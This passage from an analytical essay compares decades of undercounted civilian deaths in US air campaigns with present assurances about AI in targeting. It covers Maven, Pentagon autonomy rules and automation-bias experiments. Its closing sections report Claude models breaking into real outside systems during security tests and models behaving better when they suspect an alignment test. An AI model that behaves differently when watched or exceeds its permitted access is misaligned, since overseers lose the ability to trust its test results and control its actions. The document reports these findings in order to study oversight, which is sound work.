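| Raqqa, 2017: 178 civilian deaths | 641 to 1,600 | Amnesty and Airwars | 3.6 to 9 |
| Somalia, 2007 to 2025: 5 civilian deaths | 91 to 167 | Airwars | 18 to 33 |
| Gaza, May 2024: 53 per cent of the dead were civilians | 83 per cent, a year later | Leaked Israeli database and Gaza's health ministry | 1.6 |
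| Yemen, 2025: 153 civilian deaths | 208 to 238 | Mwatana, Airwars and the Yemen Data Project | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Pakistan, August 2010 to June 2011: no civilian deaths | 76 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | undefined |

People often quote a single factor for a campaign, such as six for the drone strikes, ten for Raqqa and 31 for Iraq, but each factor depends on which figures they divide. The factor of ten for Raqqa is the highest estimate divided by an early official toll of 159, and the factor for Iraq falls from 31 to 22 when the comparison uses deaths per strike. A factor of three to six is well supported for Kosovo and the drone strikes, and at least four is likely for Raqqa. The evidence from Iraq and Somalia points to larger factors but is less exact.

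Yemen's ratio of about 1.5 makes the Pentagon's count look better than it was, because two very deadly strikes dominate both death totals. The Pentagon accepted civilian deaths in three incidents and Airwars recorded them in at least 30, a ratio of ten by incidents. That ratio would fall to 1.7 if the Pentagon accepted all 15 cases it still had open.

Claims about whether weapons hit their targets were off by less. The two clearest cases, the F-117 and the Tomahawk, have ratios below two, partly because a hit rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Comparing miss rates removes that limit. The F-117's claimed miss rate was 20 per cent and GAO's figure was 30 to 45 per cent, a ratio of 1.5 to 2.3. The Tomahawk's miss ratio is about 3.3. The Gaza ratio is limited in the same way as the hit ratios and could not have exceeded 1.9 even if all the dead had been civilians. The larger errors about weapons,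 for the Patriot and the Kosovo tanks, were in claims about what the weapons had destroyed, and the Patriot's ratio counts every engagement without evidence of success as a failure.

### What the table cannot show

Every case is in the table because somebody investigated it, and investigators tend to choose claims they doubt. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, the official count correctly records 15 civilian deaths from 90 strikes but only five of the 50 deaths from the other ten. Investigators who visit only those ten will find that the count was too low by a factor of ten, but the factor for the whole campaign is 65 divided by 20, or 3.25. Khan and Gopal's survey avoided this problem within the three places they chose, because they looked for every strike there.

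Selection also hides some of the worst undercounts. Nobody counted the dead along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and few reporters reached Pakistan's tribal areas. The New York Times checked cases the military had dismissed as well as ones it had accepted, and concluded that no one can determine the full toll of the air war against the Islamic State. The table probably makes claims about well-reported wars look less accurate than they were, and claims about places outsiders could not visit look more accurate.

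Independent counts can be badly wrong too. In 2006 The Lancet published a household survey that put violent deaths in Iraq since the 2003 invasion at about 601,000. Two years later the Iraq Family Health Survey, by Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 for almost the same period, after interviewing about five times as many households in far more places. The Lancet survey sampled only 47 clusters of homes, so a few badly hit streets could have distorted the result. The later survey may be too low, because its interviewers worked for the government and could not enter some dangerous areas. But its upper limit of 223,000 is still far below the Lancet survey's lower limit of about 426,000. If the later estimate is about right, dividing the Lancet figure by an official count would give a ratio about four times too large.

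Critics can also compare numbers that measure different things. Amos Fox, a military theorist at the University of Reading, compares the Pentagon's figure of 320 to 1,400 civilian deaths in the battle for Mosul with outside estimates of 10,000 to 11,000. The highest outside estimate is about 34 times the Pentagon's lowest figure, but this ratio does not by itself confirm the Iraqi survey, because the outside estimates include deaths caused by Iraqi forces. Fox concedes that public information cannot establish how many civilians each side killed.

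The boldest claims cannot be scored by dividing the later death count by the claimed one. "The most precise air campaign in history" contains no number, and a claim of zero deaths makes the ratio undefined whether one person died or 76. A forecast with a probability is easier to judge. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* estimated that about 8 per cent of strikes there since 2011 had harmed civilians. A planner who had given each strike a 95 per cent chance of harming no civilians would have been slightly overconfident. An official who said that no strike had harmed civilians would have been wrong, even though about 92 per cent of the strikes harmed none.

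### Tests, and judging strikes from the air

Claims based on tests are often too optimistic because combat is harder than testing. This explains the errors in claims about the bombsight, whose crews practised in clear weather with nobody shooting at them. If test conditions were the main cause of all the errors, the gap should have closed as weapons gained combat experience. It largely did for hitting the aim point. The ratio fell from more than four in the Second World War to below two in 1991, and even Khan agrees that American bombs now almost always hit their targets. The factors for civilian deaths did not fall in the same way, and claims about those deaths never rested on tests.

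A better explanation for the low official counts is that attackers judged their own strikes, mostly from the air. According to a report by Larry Lewis, summarised by Duck of Minerva, attackers misidentify people because irregular fighters are hard to tell from civilians, and the military then assesses the damage by aerial surveillance, which repeats the mistake. In November 2015 American forces bombed a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The New York Times found that a military review had later identified the object as a child, who died in the strike. The reviewers caught that error, but in most cases they had only the same kind of video that had misled the crew.

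If this explanation is right, official counts should improve when reviewers use other evidence, and in these cases they did. After the Mosul bombing of March 2017, investigators went to the site, and their count came close to the lowest outside estimates. For the three Yemeni strikes, where official and outside figures also nearly agreed, Central Command used open-source reporting as well as intelligence and imagery, according to the Associated Press. These are only a few cases, all widely publicised, and the military may have looked harder because the public was watching.

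The same weakness can also produce overcounts. Crews over Laos saw fires and reported destroyed trucks, and pilots over Kosovo saw hits on what looked like tanks. Attackers in the air are likely to overestimate enemy damage and undercount civilians, because they can see the flash of a strike but not the people indoors.

Better information systems do not necessarily correct this. Lindsay (2017), in *Target Practice*, studied a special operations task force in Anbar, western Iraq, whose staff spent their days building and sharing files on targets. He concluded that the system amplified the preferences of the naval commandos who ran it and did little to clarify what was happening in the province. He also could not measure the raids' effect on the political situation that was supposed to justify them.

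### Who counts as a civilian

Definitions matter most when officials treat a whole group of people as fighters. In 2025 American forces killed more than 120 people in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon counts none of them as civilians in its annual report. Turse reports that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. Counting all the dead as civilians would raise the Pentagon's civilian toll for 2025 from 153 to more than 273, even with no new evidence about who was on the boats.

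Vocabulary can have the same effect in individual strikes. In 2010 Sewall led a study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan with analysts from JCOA, the Pentagon's lessons unit. They warned that "military-age male" implied a fighter, that troops described anyone digging as someone planting a bomb, and that a shovel could become a "long-barreled weapon" in a radio report. They also examined 43 incidents in which troops used warnings or force against people who approached or behaved unexpectedly. The person had clearly shown hostile intent at the start in only four of them. Someone was hurt in most of the 43 incidents, so they do not show how often troops judged correctly.

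Differing definitions of who counts as a civilian can't explain most of the gap in Iraq and Syria, because many of the uncounted dead were children. These definitions matter more for the drone strikes, though even there the government seems to have missed some deaths altogether.

### Secrecy and incentives

In 2010, American policy was not to report the civilian casualties that American forces caused. Officials also did not use the military's records to comment on the accuracy of other people's counts, according to the JCOA study. The military and outsiders therefore could not correct each other's figures. The study also found that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for examining civilian casualties as a whole.

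The evidence is mixed on whether officials were hiding accurate numbers. The Air Force analysts who turned to Human Rights Watch for data in 2009 wanted to defend air power, so they had every reason to use good internal figures if these existed. They could match only 25 of the group's 64 incidents to American strikes. At least in that case, the military had never collected the numbers.

Weak incentives help explain why it did not. An undercount rarely ended anyone's career, but a finding of civilian deaths could embarrass a whole command. After the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike, Lewis said on PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that this was unsurprising because a lack of accountability after such strikes was common. The law review article *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists other cases that officials described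 as accidents or mistakes, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 staff and patients. Even if nobody intended those deaths, as may well be true, calling a strike an accident gave officials less reason to ask why similar strikes kept happening. Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022) reports that an independent review concluded that the military repeated its mistakes because it had not shared the lessons across the department.

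### Safer strikes, riskier targets

Each new weapon was supposed to reduce civilian deaths, and two arguments explain why totals could rise anyway. Conetta thinks that air forces "spend down" the extra safety by attacking targets that put more civilians at risk. Suppose a strike on an isolated camp kills 0.1 civilians on average, and a strike on a house in a town kills one. A better weapon halves both figures. If commanders previously attacked only camps and now attack camps and houses equally, the average rises from 0.1 to about 0.28 deaths per strike, nearly triple, even though each strike kills fewer civilians on average than the old weapon would have against the same target.

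Conetta adds that accurate weapons may make leaders readier to start wars, and may let them destroy a government so quickly that chaos follows. He notes that the United States has carried out air campaigns in a dozen countries since the Cold War. Leaders had many other reasons for those wars, so the argument about riskier targets is easier to test. The rate of deaths per bomb was higher in Afghanistan in 2001 than in Kosovo, which fits that argument, as does what Lewis told Khan about attacks in city streets.

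Fox's "Precision Paradox" makes a different argument, that accurate strikes are often ineffective, so the attacker strikes again, and civilian deaths and destruction accumulate. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters survived accurate strikes by moving through tunnels to the next building, which then became a target. American forces also bombed unimportant objects to encourage Iraqi troops to advance. A US Army study of the battle found that destroying buildings did not have a comparable effect on the fighters inside them.

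Needing more strikes doesn't by itself make precise weapons deadlier for civilians than unguided ones. If, for example, a guided strike kills 0.5 civilians on average and achieves its purpose one time in four, the attacker needs four strikes on average and kills two civilians. If an unguided strike kills 1.5 and works half the time, the attacker needs two and kills three. For Fox to be right that the two ways of fighting are about equally destructive, guided strikes would have to fail much more often than that, and he acknowledges that nobody can refight Mosul with unguided bombs to test this. He also accepts that claims about sparing civilians are truer of counter-terrorism strikes than of large battles. His paradox is most useful as a warning against judging a battle by the risk of each strike. RAND criticized the planning for Raqqa for doing this.

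Both arguments explain why more civilians died than people had been led to expect, but not why officials then failed to count those deaths. A commander who knowingly attacked riskier targets and assessed the results accurately would report a high toll, and the undercount factor would be close to one.

### The certainty trough

The people who made the most confident claims were rarely the ones who had collected the evidence. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, noticed this pattern while studying how engineers and officers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it.

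His alternative is a curve that plots uncertainty against distance from the work of producing the facts. Uncertainty is high among the people who run the tests, because they know how many assumptions lie behind each figure. American crews, for example, tested their missiles over the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, and specialists had to argue that the results would carry over. Uncertainty is lowest, at the "trough" of the curve, among committed users such as programme managers and senior officers, who depend on the weapon but see only the final number. It rises again among outsiders and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers.

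Several of the claims came from officials far from the data and went further than the data allowed. President Bush told the workers who built the Patriot that its record was near-perfect, but the crews' data were too thin to support any success rate. Brennan announced that drones had killed no civilians, although the analysts who compiled the CIA's records often did not know whom the strikes had killed. Critics far from the data have sometimes overestimated the harm, as Greenpeace did when it claimed 15,000 civilian deaths in the 1991 war.

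The curve does not fit every case. General Slay directed the bombing in Laos, which made him a committed user, yet he came to doubt there was proof that the sensor-guided night attacks had killed a single truck. The Army's Patriot managers saw how weak their evidence was and still defended a success rate of 70 per cent. Managers and senior officials also have the most to lose from a bad result, so the curve is hard to separate from ordinary self-interest. It describes confidence, not accuracy, so a doubter can be as wrong as a believer. Its practical use is as a reason to ask whether the person making a claim has seen the underlying data or only a summary.

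### Orders and hardware

The best evidence that orders affect civilian deaths more than new equipment does comes from Afghanistan, where commanders changed the rules while the aircraft and bombs stayed much the same. From 2007 to mid-2009, air strikes accounted for 60 per cent of the civilian deaths caused by American forces. The United Nations attributed 200 civilian deaths to 40 air strikes in six months, according to *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

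On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces, issued a tactical directive that restricted air strikes. His troops could still defend themselves, but he told them to break off a fight with the Taliban if calling in bombs or artillery would endanger civilians. He warned that they could win "tactical victories" and still suffer strategic defeats by killing civilians.

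Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that close air support sorties, which back up troops on the ground, rose from 19,092 in 2008 to 26,474 in 2009. But crews dropped fewer bombs after the directive and more often flew low over the enemy as a show of force. The JCOA study found that civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about 50 per cent between the first half of 2009 and the first half of 2010, even though there were more troops and more operations. Casualties from fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 per cent and those from helicopters by 30 per cent, though the helicopter decline would have been larger without the attack in Uruzgan.

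The wording of the directive may have mattered less than McChrystal's insistence on it. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), an official news report, described it as much clearer than earlier guidance about air support. The study's researchers compared the texts and found little in it that commanders had not already ordered in 2008 and early 2009. McChrystal told them that directives "only get you so far" and that he had to keep asking questions before people believed he was serious. Crews began asking ground troops whether they had seen children and who had identified the target.

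The first half of 2009 included an unusually deadly strike in Farah province, so casualties would probably have fallen somewhat even without the directive. But the number of harmful air incidents also roughly halved, which a single strike cannot explain. The directive did not prevent the Kunduz strike of September 2009, in which aircraft hit hijacked fuel tankers and killed 142 people, according to AOAV's *Air Power in Afghanistan* (2014). Type Investigations (2013) cites the same joint study as evidence that the directives were "less than ideally effective".

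The total number of civilians whom international forces killed or injured stayed roughly level, because shootings at checkpoints and in firefights increased as air casualties declined. The directive worked for air strikes, the subject on which it was most specific. Some troops in the south believed that a separate ban on warning shots had made checkpoints more dangerous by removing a step before lethal force.

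Evidence from periods when the rules were loosened is consistent with this. Kelly notes in *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* that General David Petraeus reversed McChrystal's restrictions in the year from mid-2010, the period covered by Lewis's comparison of drones and crewed aircraft. The Trump administration relaxed the rules again in 2017. Between 2016 and 2019 the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by about 330 per cent, according to a Costs of War project study covered in The Diplomat's *Report With Relaxed Restrictions More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020).

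That is more than a fourfold rise, but American aircraft also released about five and a half times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016, so deaths per weapon did not increase. More people seem to have died under the looser rules mainly because the rules allowed more strikes. McChrystal's order, by contrast, also made crews more careful about each strike.

In Pakistan, *A More Just Drone War Is Within Reach* (2022) estimates that the near-certainty rule and the deliberations before it prevented about 12 civilian casualties a month, or two per strike. It puts the share of casualties who were intended targets at 95 per cent. The estimate of casualties prevented depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the rule, and casualties had started to fall before it. Still, the CIA used much the same drones throughout, so better aircraft probably don't explain the fall.

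### Did restraint cost anything?

Many soldiers thought the directive put them in danger. Troops ambushed at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, on 8 September 2009 believed it had denied them air support. An investigation found that communications had broken down at their headquarters, and the directive allowed air strikes in situations like theirs. But the JCOA researchers found that some mid-level commanders had added stricter rules of their own, so the complaint had some basis.

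Other evidence suggests that restraint could help the campaign. An Air Force-funded study of Afghan districts, described in Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*, found that after an incident in which international forces harmed civilians, a district had six more violent clashes over the next six weeks than similar districts without one. The average incident killed or wounded two people. The researchers thought that insurgents were gaining recruits as a result. But fighting may already have been about to intensify in those districts, and comparing similar districts can only partly rule that out.

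The joint study described one special operations force that changed how it chose targets and reduced civilian casualties without losing effectiveness. It also found that international forces were about three times as likely to harm civilians when they operated without Afghan troops, who were better at reading local behaviour. The researchers cautioned that forces may have taken Afghan partners on easier missions.

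Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, and Shaver and Shapiro (2017), in *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, argue more generally that sparing civilians is good strategy. The argument is strongest in a war for the support of the population. According to the joint study, commanders fighting a powerful army could be expected to give civilian casualties a lower priority, and the Afghan results are little evidence of the military disadvantages of restraint in such a war.

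### The more favourable reading

Sewall sees the same decades as a period of learning. She argues that modern American air campaigns kill "surprisingly few" civilians by historical standards, and that better technology did not automatically produce this result. In the 1990s, she writes, incidents such as the Amiriyah shelter bombing led politicians to restrict air power. The Air Force responded with new tactics, planning tools and weapons, partly to keep its freedom to operate. Its analysts' 2009 study found that strikes on buildings were considerably more likely to harm civilians, probably because crews could not see under roofs, a finding that can change tactics.

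*Chasing Success* is more convincing on long-term rates. Deaths per ton of bombs in 1991 and 1999 were a small fraction of those in Germany, and planners in 2003 took far more care over fixed targets than their predecessors had. The book also helps explain the overconfident claims, because each real improvement raised expectations that the next campaign could not meet. Its title refers to this pattern.

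The account is weaker on how well the lessons lasted. Sewall's own team found in 2010 that forces in Afghanistan had often failed to adopt methods that had worked in Iraq, and the independent review of 2022 found much the same problem. Sewall, who wrote the book for the Air Force's research institute, warned in 2016 that an institution's commitment to sparing civilians involves trade-offs and "may remain fragile". In 2017 the United States loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan.

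## What the record implies for assurances about AI today

Officials and companies now give three main assurances about AI in war: the software finds the right target (accuracy), a person approves each strike (human control), and the system stays within its instructions (restraint). Defence ministries and Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, mostly promise accuracy and human control. AI companies such as Anthropic make most of the claims about restraint, because they train the models.

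### Accuracy

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the checks for civilians that Palantir demonstrated at an exhibition in Washington in 2025. When an officer proposes a target, the software searches a circle around it for schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the Pentagon's no-strike list, and the user can add other lists. An optional AI tool searches reports, photographs and video for signs of civilians, and the officer accepts or rejects what it finds.

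Failure to detect civilians was a factor at most of the sites Khan's team visited, so such a tool could save lives. But the commander chooses the size of the circle, the lists and the number of checks. If the circle has a radius of 100 metres, a school 150 metres away will not appear, although a 2,000-pound bomb can kill people at that distance. The no-strike list can also be out of date, as it reportedly was before the Minab strike, so Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations and social media. The magazine gives no figure for how often the tool misses civilians.

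The latest public figures for Maven's object recognition are from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has very probably improved since then, but the Pentagon appears to have published no newer figure.

Later claims about Maven mostly concern efficiency, and they can change when repeated. Probasco compared 20 people using Maven with a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Maven cut the time needed "to accurately target" by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100, a saving in staff seems to have become a saving in time. Neither version gives the share of targets that officers identified correctly.

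The promise of perfect aim has also returned. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026), written by an Air Force colonel in a personal capacity, predicts that "one shot, one kill" will become standard for almost every class of weapon, with AI recognising the type of target and steering the weapon to the target's weakest point. The prediction may well be right about hitting the aim point, since guidance has steadily improved. But the slogan in 1991 was "one target, one bomb", and GAO found that an average of four bombs were used per target.

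Dougherty is less convincing in calling it "only a short step" from recognizing decoys to picking a target out from other objects. A missile can tell an aircraft from a flare by shape and movement, but whether a man with a shovel is a farmer or a fighter often depends on facts that no camera records.

David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that these tools were "very, very useful" but would not apply to a war with China, where American forces might attack thousands of targets a day. He expected most of those targets to be far from civilians. An anonymous Pentagon official was more worried, because speed greatly increases the risk to civilians and Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

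### Human control on paper

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

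The officials must confirm, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, that operators are adequately trained, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the environment requires a new approval, and testers must check that software updates have not weakened safety features. The Army's Patriot units had no rules this strict in 1991, when they ran without data recorders.

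The directive leaves several gaps. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. It sets no error rate and calls only for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. The technology must be open to audit by "relevant personnel", but nobody has to publish test results. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not cover the CIA, which carried out the drone strikes in Pakistan.

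The largest gap concerns software like Maven. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if software found and ranked the targets. Systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive. The strictest checks, which apply to weapons that choose their own targets, therefore don't cover the AI that American forces used in Iran to help people choose targets.

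Human approval is the main safeguard for that kind of AI. Admiral Cooper vouched for it in the strikes on Iran, and the Israeli military says its analysts make the final decision on targets. A Palantir engineer told the magazine that targeting is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

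### Experiments on approving a machine's advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied the description of the adviser, which had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested.

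In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. About half the trials involved correct advice, so these shares understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than excessive trust. The 45 per cent figure is probably inflated. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The figure probably includes many trials in which someone's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

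The results are encouraging about one part of human control. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, the error rate that officers reported for Israel's Lavender system. If reviewers did as well as the cadets, they would approve about eight of the 100 wrong targets. But the cadets had formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and the picture they were shown contained the right answer. An officer reviewing a target usually sees the proposal first, and the evidence may come from the same faulty file as the proposal. Without independent evidence, a careful reviewer could approve all 100 wrong targets.

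Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, and trusting a well-tested system more is sensible. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to what they had been told about testing, so an exaggerated assurance could make reviewers less careful.

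Better software can have a similar effect. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, one system gets 1,000 of 10,000 targets wrong and its reviewers miss 8 per cent of the errors, so 80 wrong targets get through. A better system gets 100 wrong, but its reviewers have come to trust it and miss half of the errors, so the number of wrong targets that get through falls only to 50.

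Other studies suggest professionals are less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all had experts doing work similar to their own jobs. Targeting officers are experts too, but few of these studies are likely to have reproduced the pressure of a war's opening days.

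People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's advice. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and autonomous weapons

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought a promise that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to this demand, and that the Pentagon's latest contract wording made almost no progress on either point (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience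 bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons over reliability. In its public statement, Anthropic called partly autonomous weapons vital and said fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. But it said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that it would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

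In the first public reply, Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the matter, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views.

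On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in the New York Post. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

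Both sides therefore argued that Claude might fail in combat. Anthropic feared it would attack the wrong people, and the government feared it would stop working. Neither supported its argument with a published failure rate. The court decided whether the Pentagon had adequate grounds for its decision, not whether Claude is reliable enough for any particular weapon.

Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than a supplier's praise of its own product, because the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But a reputation for caution also has commercial value, so the warning was not purely against its interest. The dispute has little bearing on strikes like the one on Minab. Claude was already in use inside Maven during the war with Iran, with people approving the targets, and neither of Anthropic's two conditions prohibited that.

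### Testing for restraint

Restraint is harder to test than accuracy, because a model that breaks its instructions might also hide that it did. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the danger of serious harm from models acting against their overseers' intentions as low, up from its previous rating of very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this conclusion in October.

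Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

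METR got much more access for a November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the evidence, but they know how much of it is missing, which they have rarely been able to learn from the Pentagon's summaries of its casualty assessments.

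Unlike bombsights, AI models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced a model's covert rule-breaking and that unawareness increased it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test. That does not prove the model would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test, but it makes good test results harder to interpret.

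### Is the weapons record a fair guide?

The best reason to apply the weapons record to military AI is that the same institutions are giving the assurances. Central Command, which ran the air war against the Islamic State and judged the results of its own strikes, also ran the war in Iran. Its records of what Maven displayed are secret, as its drone video was. New software also has to move from trials to combat. Earlier claims often failed at that step, and so did Maven's first models in Somalia.

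Software does have advantages over bombs. Developers can run a new version on thousands of old cases before anyone uses it, which nobody could do with a Patriot missile. A system can also log what it showed, to whom and for how long. With such logs, investigators could establish whether Maven proposed a given target and how many seconds an officer spent on it. When they find a fault, developers can correct every copy at once, whereas air forces had to retrain crews one by one. (Every copy also shares the fault until then.)

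These advantages help outsiders only if someone releases the results, and the Pentagon has not released its Minab inquiry. Strike logs also contain only what the attacker knows about who died, so they would not correct an undercount.

Some AI developers have been more open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

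Anthropic's first count was too low, as official counts of civilian deaths usually were, and it found the error while preparing material for an outsider. But it published the correction within weeks, along with the number of transcripts searched. The weakness of the search is that Claude did the second stage, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged. A fault shared by the models could therefore have affected both the incidents and the search for them.

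*The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay, reports that OpenAI predicted how often a model would misbehave after release and then compared the predictions with what happened. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if OpenAI expected misbehavior in one message in 10,000, the true rate would typically be between one in 6,700 and one in 15,000. The method could not measure misbehavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI checked its own predictions, but it published the size of its error, which no official in the earlier wars did.

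The weapons record is therefore a good guide for judging what militaries say about AI-assisted strikes, because the claims that proved most wrong were about who had died, and militaries still count the dead in much the same way. It is a weaker guide for judging what AI companies say about their models' behavior in ordinary use, because those companies can observe most of what their models do and have begun to publish failures. They lose much of that advantage once a military runs the models on secret networks.

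### A worked example: one strike in 100

Suppose an official says that fewer than one AI-assisted strike in 100 harms civilians. Past counts of strikes that harmed civilians were too low by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in Kosovo, ten in Yemen and 31 in the Iraqi survey. Applied to a claimed rate of 1 per cent, those factors would give a true rate of 3 to 31 per cent. The claim may still be correct, because investigators tend to examine claims they doubt, so the past factors may not be typical.

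Suppose that outsiders draw 100 strikes at random from the complete list, visit every site and find no civilian harm. If the true share of strikes that harmed civilians is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100.

| True share of strikes that harm civilians | Chance that 100 random strikes show no harm |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 4.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
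| 10 per cent | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 31 per cent | practically zero |

Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have produced the result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^100 equal to 0.05 gives a p of 2.95 per cent, so the check puts an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the true rate. Dividing three by the number of cases without harm gives roughly the same limit. The check rules out the Yemeni and Iraqi factors but does not prove the official right. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the outsiders would need 299 strikes in a row without harm.

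Even so, 100 visits that found no civilian harm would change a reasonable listener's opinion a great deal. A listener who began by thinking that rates of 1, 3, 10 and 31 per cent were equally likely would expect about 11 per cent of strikes to harm civilians. After the visits, that listener should give the official's figure of 1 per cent a probability of 88 per cent and expect a rate of about 1.2 per cent.

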